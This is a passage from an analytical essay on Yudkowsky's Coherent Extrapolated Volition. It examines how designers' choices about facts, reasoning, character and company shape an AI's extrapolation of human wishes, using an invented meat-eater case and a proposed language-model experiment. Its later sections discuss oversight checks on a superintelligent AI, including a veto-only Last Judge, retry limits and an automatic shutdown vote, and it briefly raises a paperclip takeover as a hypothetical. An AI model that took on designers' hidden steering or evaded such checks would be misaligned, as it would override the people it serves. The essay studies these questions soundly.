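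Outside experiments, better-informed people may disagree more. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) showed that when political leaders are united, the people who follow politics most closely are the most likely to share their view. When leaders are divided, those on the left and right who follow politics closely move further apart, as they did over the Vietnam War. Because the public gets facts together with signals about which side to take, this finding doesn't isolate the effect of facts. It is still a good reason not to read convergence into Bartels's and Althaus's estimates, since the informed people they studied had been exposed to the same signals.

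Philosophers, who think about moral questions for a living, have not converged either. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, respondents split roughly into thirds over whether ethics is fundamentally about consequences, duties or virtues.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies facts and reasoning independently on a question about what people want. Paxton and his colleagues came closest, but they varied the quality of an argument, which already contains some reasoning. The obvious design would give one group new facts and extra time to think, a second only the facts, a third only the time, and a fourth neither. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of people who support a policy.

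| | Little time to think | More time to think |
|---|---|---|
| No new facts | 40% | 42% |
| New facts | 45% | 65% |

The facts raise support by 5 points among people with little time and by 23 points among people with more. The difference, 18 points, measures how much the effect of each change depends on the other. If it were close to zero over many questions and many lengths of time, the knowledge clause would have a measurable effect of its own. If it were usually large, no single number could describe the effect of the facts.

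Language models are convenient subjects for such a test. Developers can limit how much reasoning a model writes before it answers, and an experimenter can run the same model thousands of times with and without a page of facts. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested every combination of these two changes on moral or policy questions. The facts should be about events after the model's training or about an imaginary town, because the page would only remind the model of facts that may have been in its training data. The runs without facts should include an equally long page of irrelevant text. A factual quiz at the end would show whether extra reasoning had merely helped the model recall facts from its training, which would again mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of information.

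The experimenter would also have to vary the wording. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found in 2025 that several language models favoured answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could reverse when the same choice was phrased differently. Without a range of wordings, the experimenter could easily mistake this bias for an effect of facts or reasoning.

A more interesting version would ask the model to predict people's opinions instead of giving its own, which are not anyone's volition. Researchers could interview volunteers, have the model predict what each would say in all four conditions, and then randomly assign each volunteer to one condition. This would test extrapolation itself, though only a very small extrapolation. If the model predicted the effect of the facts but not the effect of extra thought, that would also show that the "thinking faster" clause is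 harder to extrapolate than the "knowing more" clause.

### From one fact to all of them

Even a perfect set of such experiments would cover changes that are tiny compared with those in Yudkowsky's formula. Small experiments are quite good at refuting sweeping claims. The answers of Gilens's respondents are hard to reconcile with the idea that facts can change what people want only by changing who they are, and the philosophers' answers with the idea that expertise removes the influence of order. But using a small effect to predict a large one is much riskier.

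The effect of learning one fact can depend on what else a person learns. Learning that crime is falling may make someone less keen on prisons, but not if they also learn that prisons are the reason. Ten facts form 45 pairs that might interact, and a thousand form 499,500, not counting groups of three or more. Researchers could measure the effect of every fact separately and still have little idea what a person would want after learning them all.

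Large changes may also differ in kind from small ones. None of the participants in New Haven had to live another life or acquire a new emotional capacity to understand the airport, so the weekend could not test Sobel and Rosati's concern. It also cannot show whether order would still matter after a thousand years of thought. Effects that survive a short pause might fade over a longer one, or might build on each other until two copies of the same person had nothing in common.

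The people in these experiments could also say afterwards what they thought. If an AI correctly predicted how a single fact or a single weekend of discussion would affect them, that would be some evidence that its model of them was good, but all of that evidence would come from cases where people can still be consulted.

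## Where the designers' choices enter

Nobody can interview a person who has learned everything and then grown up for another fifty years, or hear their objections, so the designers of the extrapolation procedure have to decide beforehand whatever Yudkowsky's formula leaves open. If the result depends mainly on these decisions, the AI will be carrying out the designers' wishes in humanity's name. Designers can steer people a long way with true facts alone, so their influence isn't confined to the character clause, even though changing someone's feelings sounds far more intrusive than telling them facts.

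### What the wording leaves open

In the diamond case a designer has almost nothing to decide, because only one fact matters and any way of telling Fred will do. Larger extrapolations require many decisions. The designer can check some of them against the world, as when someone opens a box, some against logic, as when someone multiplies 83 by 97, and some against the person's own wishes. For the rest, nothing except the designer's own opinion could show that a decision was a mistake.

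| Clause | What a designer has to set | What could correct a bad setting |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether each added belief is true | The world |
| Knowledge | Which truths to add | The person's wishes, if there are questions he or she wants answered; otherwise nothing |
| Knowledge | Their form, such as figures or film | The world, if the form gives a false impression; otherwise the person's wishes or nothing |
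| Knowledge | Their order | The person's wishes, if he or she has any about it |
| Reasoning | The method of thinking | Logic, where someone can check the answer; otherwise the person's own standards of argument |
| Reasoning | The stopping point | Logic, where there is a proof to reach; otherwise nothing |
| Character | Which wishes about oneself count | The person's other wishes, unless they conflict |
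| Growing up | Who meets whom, and for how long | The wishes of everyone involved, unless they conflict |
| None | The order of the clauses | Nothing, if each order produces a person who is content with it |
| None | The total distance | The person's agreement, at short distance; nothing at long distance |
| None | Whose wishes to extrapolate | Nothing |

A designer who adds only true beliefs must still choose which truths to add, in what form and in what order, and checking more facts won't settle those choices. When people call the knowledge clause objective, they are usually thinking of whether the added beliefs are true, which is the only part of the design that can always be corrected by checking the facts.

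Settings that no clause specifies can matter just as much. The monk Tomas stayed in his religious order or left it depending on which clause the AI applied first. Yudkowsky treats how far to extrapolate as something the AI might adjust until people's wishes cohere, so two designers who agreed about every clause could still get different results by stopping at different distances.

The designers also have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Arbital recommends everyone now alive, and considers why the AI should not also include other mammals, all intelligent beings or the dead. If people would care about mammals after reflection, their extrapolated wishes will protect mammals anyway, whereas including mammals from the start could make a mistake permanent. Living people are also an obvious group to agree on because they are the ones who could object to being left out. A commenter on the page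 wasn't persuaded that any one group stands out, since someone rich might propose weighting people by their present influence and someone with many children might propose counting future generations. The commenter added that equal votes would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, which seems a poor way to avoid conflict over AI.

The argument about mammals also depends on whom the designers choose to extrapolate, because it works only if those people would reach the right view of mammals. Extrapolating humans alone can't show that it was right to leave everyone else out.

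### Which clause is most exposed?

The character clause arguably leaves designers the most choice. People have many wishes about themselves, and these often conflict. Fred may want to be more forgiving and also harder to cheat. Whether the extrapolated Fred lends money to a cousin who has let him down before will depend on which wish the designer puts first. Facts about the cousin won't show which should come first, and Fred may never have ranked them. The designer also has to decide what counts as a wish. A resolution Fred has kept for twenty years presumably does, but something he said at a funeral is a less clear case.

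The opposite argument is that the character clause is the least exposed to designers' choices, because the person's own wishes guide it. It refers to the people "we wished we were", so a designer who would like everyone to be a pacifist can't use it on Fred unless Fred has some wish in that direction. The "knew more" clause has no such limit, and an expert chooses the facts. This argument is persuasive when a person's wishes are clear, but when they conflict or hardly exist, someone else has to decide which changes to make.

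A third answer is that the knowledge clause is the most dangerous because it looks neutral. Brandt's theory, which tests desires by exposing them to facts and logic, is an example. The philosopher John Rawls had asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Adrian Piper explains in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, that critics accused Rawls of building a liberal democratic idea of justice into the conditions of the choice. Brandt tried to avoid this complaint by relying only on facts and logic. It is doubtful that he succeeded, since someone still has to specify which facts. Egonsson, who has written a book on full-information accounts, treats how to word an information requirement, and whether it can be neutral, as problems in their own right.

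These answers conflict less than they seem to, because a designer's choice can be large without being hidden. A designer who ranks forgiveness above toughness has to write that ranking into the procedure, where Fred's friends can object to it. It is much harder to object when a designer selects ten thousand facts about forgiveness. Even if the designer publishes the whole list, a critic who checks every entry will find no errors and has to notice which facts are missing.

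### All the facts or only the relevant ones

A designer cannot avoid selecting facts by adding all of them, because no human being could hold them all. Someone who took in one fact every second, day and night, for eighty years would learn about 2.5 billion, which is less than one for each person now alive.

The AI could write the beliefs straight into its model of Fred, so that he wouldn't have to learn them. But attention is limited as well as storage. Piper quotes Brandt as saying that people can't get every feature of their options "adequately, or even equally, before the mind at the same time". A Fred with billions of beliefs would still think about only a few of them when he made a choice, so someone would have to decide which ones came to mind. The designer could enlarge Fred's mind so that he could consider them all at once, but then the knowledge clause would depend on the reasoning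 clause, and the designer would have to choose among many ways to enlarge a mind.

The alternative is to add only the relevant facts, which requires a standard of relevance. Murphy points out that Sidgwick and Railton start from full information, while Brandt starts only from established facts. Brandt then counts a fact as relevant only if representing it would have a specific effect on the person's desires. This looks ideal for a designer who wants to avoid choosing the facts, since relevance depends on the person's own reactions.

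Piper objects that Brandt's standard of relevance is circular. Information is relevant if it affects a desire, and it affects a desire if it is relevant, so nobody can assess its content separately from its effect. Piper imagines someone who wants to drink themselves into oblivion and reads in a medical journal that alcohol damages the liver and shortens life. If the desire stays the same, the medical facts were by definition irrelevant, however important they seem to everyone else. And if no information affects the desire, Brandt has to call it rational.

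Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, makes the same complaint, using the example of people who eat compulsively although they know the dangers. Brandt foresaw this result and accepted it, writing that some desires resist every influence because people learned them so firmly when they were young, and that these count as rational under his definition. Sennett thinks it would be more natural to call desires that facts can't change neither rational nor irrational. A designer of CEV would likewise have to decide whether a craving that survived everything the AI added was part of the person's volition or just something that information can't change.

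But any circularity in Brandt's standard doesn't make it unusable. A substance is soluble if it dissolves, and we can test this by putting it in water. Similarly, an AI could run its model of the drinker with and without a certain fact and see whether the desire changes.

The main problem with the test is that it selects the wrong facts. It leaves out facts that should have moved someone but didn't. People recognise such cases themselves, and Brandt quotes a psychologist who observed that people sometimes realise after a choice that it wasn't the best one even by their own standards. The test also includes facts that move people without giving them a reason, like the accurate film that frightened a patient out of a useful operation.

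The test's results also depend on what else the person knows or can do. If Fred can't open the locked box, learning that it holds 100 changes nothing for him, so the test would discard that fact, even though it is worth 60 to him once he can open the lock. To be thorough, the AI would have to test facts in combination, and twenty facts form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

A designer could instead add only the facts relevant to what a person already cares about. This works for Fred's diamond, and it gives the present person more say and the designer less, as Shemmer's constraint on advisors does. But someone who has never thought about animals would then learn nothing about them, including facts that might have made her care.

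### A meat-eater and two designers

In an invented case, Nadia eats meat every day and has never looked into where it comes from. Two designers, Ines and Karl, want to know what she would want if she knew. They agree about all the facts. Of every 100 pigs at the slaughterhouse that supplies her butcher, 97 are unconscious when a worker cuts their throats and 3 are not. Ines gives Nadia these figures on a page. Karl shows her a film of 100 pigs passing through the slaughterhouse, 3 of them conscious. Nadia wants to go on eating meat after reading the page, but wants to give it up after watching the film.

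Everything the two designers have told Nadia is true, and a visit to the slaughterhouse would confirm both accounts. Sobel's idea that information should give people an accurate impression helps a little. The film gives her a more accurate impression of what happens to a conscious pig, and the page of how rarely this happens. She might do best with both, but the order and the number of repetitions would still be undecided, as they were for Brandt's patient.

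Brandt's theory allows vivid and repeated presentation, but it doesn't settle the dispute. According to Piper, he also thought people learn what to want partly through conditioning. For example, they start to avoid something pleasant after the thought of it has been paired often enough with something unpleasant. Showing Nadia the film ten times fits this description. Brandt tried to exclude some influences, including other people's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificial relaxation. Sennett finds it arbitrary to exclude these but allow vividness, repetition and good timing, which don't seem to be part of the facts either. Ines could therefore complain that the film conditions Nadia, and Karl could reply that the page makes it easy for her not to think about the pigs.

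To compare the knowledge clause with the others, suppose Ines and Karl disagree about how to set all four clauses. Ines's settings add no points to Nadia's reasons for giving up meat, and each of Karl's adds some. Nadia gives up meat if she has at least 4 points. In the story above, she had a month to think, which is Karl's setting for reasoning, and Ines's settings for character and company. She therefore had 1 point before the film and 4 after it.

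| Clause | Ines's setting | Karl's setting | Points from Karl's setting | Times the wish changes, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A page of figures | A film | 3 | 5 |
| Reasoning | An hour to think | A month to think | 1 | 1 |
| Character | Her wish to honour her family's cooking | Her wish to be kinder to animals | 2 | 3 |
| Growing up | Among pig farmers | Among vegetarians | 2 | 3 |

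The last column shows how often switching one clause from Ines's setting to Karl's changes Nadia's wish. The other three clauses have two settings each, so the switch is tested in eight combinations. If the other three are all on Ines's settings, for instance, the film brings Nadia only to 3 points and she keeps eating meat. If they are all on Karl's, she already has 5 points and doesn't need the film. The lawyer John Banzhaf used the same kind of count in 1965 to measure the power of voters with unequal numbers of votes.

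On these figures, whoever controls the knowledge clause has the most influence over Nadia's wish. But suppose Karl has photographs instead of a film, and they add only 1 point. The counts are then 2 for knowledge, 2 for reasoning, 4 for character and 4 for growing up. The knowledge clause drops from most influential to joint last, although the clauses themselves haven't changed. A ban on vivid films would therefore reduce a designer's influence through facts and increase the influence of whoever chose Nadia's wishes and the company she keeps.

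We can't say which clause is most exposed to the designers' choices until we know which settings they may choose between. Counting those settings also ignores whether anything could correct the designers' choices. Nadia could say which of her two wishes about herself matters more to her and how she would like to learn about slaughterhouses. But she might refuse to watch the film because she thinks it would mislead her, or because she suspects it would show her something she ought to know.

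A 2025 online disagreement about a language model depended partly on settings of this kind. An AI researcher compared the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, a model made by Anthropic, with that of a median human. The researcher thought it was a close call and would probably choose Claude's, but said the answer depended on the setup. A critic replied that the model had covered no more than a millionth of the distance to values as good as a person's. The researcher then listed some questions they would have to settle first: whether to extrapolate a single mind or a large group, whether to make the mind more intelligent, and what to do if the extrapolated Claude simply deferred to an extrapolation of humans.

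The critic thought that counting deference would make the question empty, since a rock with "ask the researcher" written on it would then do even better than Claude. If the procedure were generous enough to study outside sources, one would only have to add about 30 bits of instructions telling Claude to carry out humanity's CEV. Adding 31 bits to GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, would work as well. Whether the procedure may consult outside sources is a setting of the knowledge clause, and in this case it determines whether the result reflects Claude's values or humanity's. The two participants also disagreed about what Claude is like underneath its behaviour, so agreeing on a setup would not have ended their dispute.

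### What Yudkowsky concedes

Yudkowsky says that the designers' choices will make huge differences whether they like it or not, and that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision. Different acceptable definitions of volition may lead to different final definitions, each the best by its own standard, or they may all lead to much the same place. If there are several endpoints, he doesn't mind which one humanity reaches, as long as it is a good place to live.

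Yudkowsky adds that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might have just as large an effect. But the bird could influence the next billion years without aiming at anything, whereas a programmer who chooses a setting for its result is trying to rule other people, and Yudkowsky objects to that much more. In his reply to Samantha Atkins, he allowed that humanity's extrapolated volitions could decide to give wise and kind people more weight, though he strongly disliked the idea. But if programmers used their own criteria of wisdom and kindness to find leaders for humanity, that would be "taking over the world by proxy".

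Someone can choose facts for their accuracy or to steer the result. Karl may pick the film because he thinks it's the most truthful account, with no idea how Nadia will respond. But if he has seen how other people respond to such films, he can aim at a result without looking at the extrapolation's output, so a rule against looking would not stop him. Nobody could tell his motive from the facts he chose.

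Since even "know more" seems value-laden, Arbital suggests that instead of defining such terms by hand, designers might first build an AI that learns what people mean by their instructions, and then tell it to carry out CEV. This would probably prevent many accidents, such as the AI adding a billion facts about gravel because the instructions didn't forbid it. But the AI would fill the gaps in the formula with what the designers meant. If Ines and Karl meant different things by "know more", Nadia's volition would still depend on which of them had given the instructions, even if the AI understood both of them perfectly.

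### Advice for an opponent

Yudkowsky's main defence against deliberate bias is a thought experiment. He imagines that al-Qaeda programmers can build a superintelligence and are sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. He asks what advice he would give them, and resolves to follow it himself. The programmers in turn consider how to advise an atheistic American Jew. One proposes telling him to study the Qur'an and do what it says, but another points out that he would never take this advice. Yudkowsky thinks they would end up giving the same advice he does, which is to extrapolate someone who knows more and is closer to your own ideals instead of trusting your present self, and to include the whole world.

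The exercise is good at excluding explicit moral content. Nobody would advise an enemy to write his own commandments into an AI, so anyone who takes the exercise seriously will leave out their own. It is less useful for settings that have no neutral position. Karl wouldn't want a designer from the meat industry to pick whichever facts sell the most meat, so he shouldn't pick whichever sell the least. But both still have to present the slaughterhouse to Nadia in some form, and ruling out choices made for their result doesn't settle which form to use.

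The example also shows how expectations about the result can influence the choice of a setting. Yudkowsky's terrorists want to extrapolate to medium distance because they think people will have accepted Islam by then. He also accepts medium distance, although he doesn't expect that result. They can agree only as long as neither knows what the extrapolation will produce.

Arbital counts this kind of agreement as one of CEV's advantages. Suppose one scientist thinks an electron weighs 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and another thinks the figure is a million times smaller. Neither would let the other program their own figure into an AI, and both would dislike a compromise. But they could agree to give the AI sound methods of inference and let it find the answer.

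An electron has a certain mass whatever method the scientists use, which limits the comparison. If they chose a bad method, its predictions would eventually fail, and both could see that it was bad. But if Ines and Karl agreed to toss a coin between the page and the film, no later measurement would show that the result was wrong. Their agreement would still have some value, since neither of them would have imposed a preference on Nadia, but it wouldn't be evidence that they had found her volition.

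### A procedure that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky relies more heavily on self-revision. Because the initial dynamic can replace itself, the programmers only need to make a satisfactory start. He worried that his rules about influence would make it too hard to move away from the programmers' first solution, so he made them optional. He also allows the procedure to be rewritten entirely if there is strong enough agreement.

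For the same reason, he prefers starting points that people can leave. In his view, an AI that acts on humanity's collective volition could decide to give each individual a separate wish. An AI that began with separate wishes could never make the reverse change, because no individual would have the authority to change the rules for everyone. By the same principle, a cautious designer could start with few facts, plainly presented, and let people ask for more. But the people deciding what to ask for would then know very little, which is the problem the knowledge clause was supposed to fix.

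Self-revision can correct a mistake only if the people the procedure consults can recognise it. Suppose a procedure presents some of its facts vividly and the rest as dry figures, then asks the people in its model what share should be vivid in the next round. If more than half of their facts have been vivid, they think dry figures conceal what matters and ask for 10 percentage points more. If less than half have been, they think vivid accounts are manipulative and ask for 10 points less. After four rounds, a procedure that starts at 60 per cent reaches 100 and one that starts at 40 reaches 0. Both then stay there, and the people in each model approve of the procedure that shaped their views.

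Real people might instead settle on the same mixture from any starting point, in which case self-revision would eventually remove the designer's influence on this setting. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could survey the possible starting points and endpoints, and extrapolate what humane philosophers would think of them, to see whether one clearly stands out. That would be worth doing, but the philosophers would have to learn about the endpoints in some form, so a designer who chose badly at the start might also have biased the survey.

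### The Last Judge

A human check on the result avoids some of these problems. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the extrapolated outcome and answer only yes or no. He would let the judge stop the AI but not adjust what it was about to do. He isn't sure that an AI would need a judge, and thinks it would be hard to set one up safely.

If the judge says no, the programmers may want to try again with a different procedure. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries, which he describes as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since picking one option out of three takes log₂ 3 bits. Sixteen tries would amount to 4 bits, and he thinks programmers should be extremely reluctant to go that far. According to Arbital, even a dozen tries would suggest that something was badly wrong with how the project generated its answers. The version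 that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

This method counts only choices that designers make after seeing a result. Ines and Karl's four pairs of settings already have sixteen combinations, or 4 bits, and the designers must pick one before the judge sees anything. If they can predict roughly where each combination leads, a limit of three tries does little to restrain them.

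Previewing the outcome of a CEV procedure can help designers catch mistakes, but it can also tempt them to override results they dislike. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who write a CEV procedure, look at the outcome before letting it run, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in combat. They might be tempted to override it. But if they refuse to look on principle, an unforeseen fault could turn their world into paperclips. A reasonable compromise is to let a single volunteer see the outcome and send out only one bit, yes or no. Arbital suggests putting the volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else about the outcome.

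Arbital also describes a check without a human judge. The people who worked on the project might fear that most of humanity, even after extrapolation, would happily create artificial people and enslave them. The AI would therefore extrapolate the contributors separately and let their extrapolated volition vote yes or no on humanity's. If it voted no, the AI would extrapolate humanity again, leaving out those parts that would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had the power to. After a second no, the AI would shut down. This openly gives the contributors more say than other people, but only the power to reject a result. But the AI would presumably extrapolate the contributors with the same facts, methods and distances as everyone else, so a bad setting could distort the check in the same way as the result.

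A human judge doesn't have this weakness, and would surely reject a world full of paperclips. But the same judge might accept both a future in which Nadia eats meat and one in which she doesn't, so approval wouldn't be evidence that Ines or Karl had chosen the right settings. The judge might also approve of an outcome after reading a page of statistics but reject the same outcome after watching a film about it.
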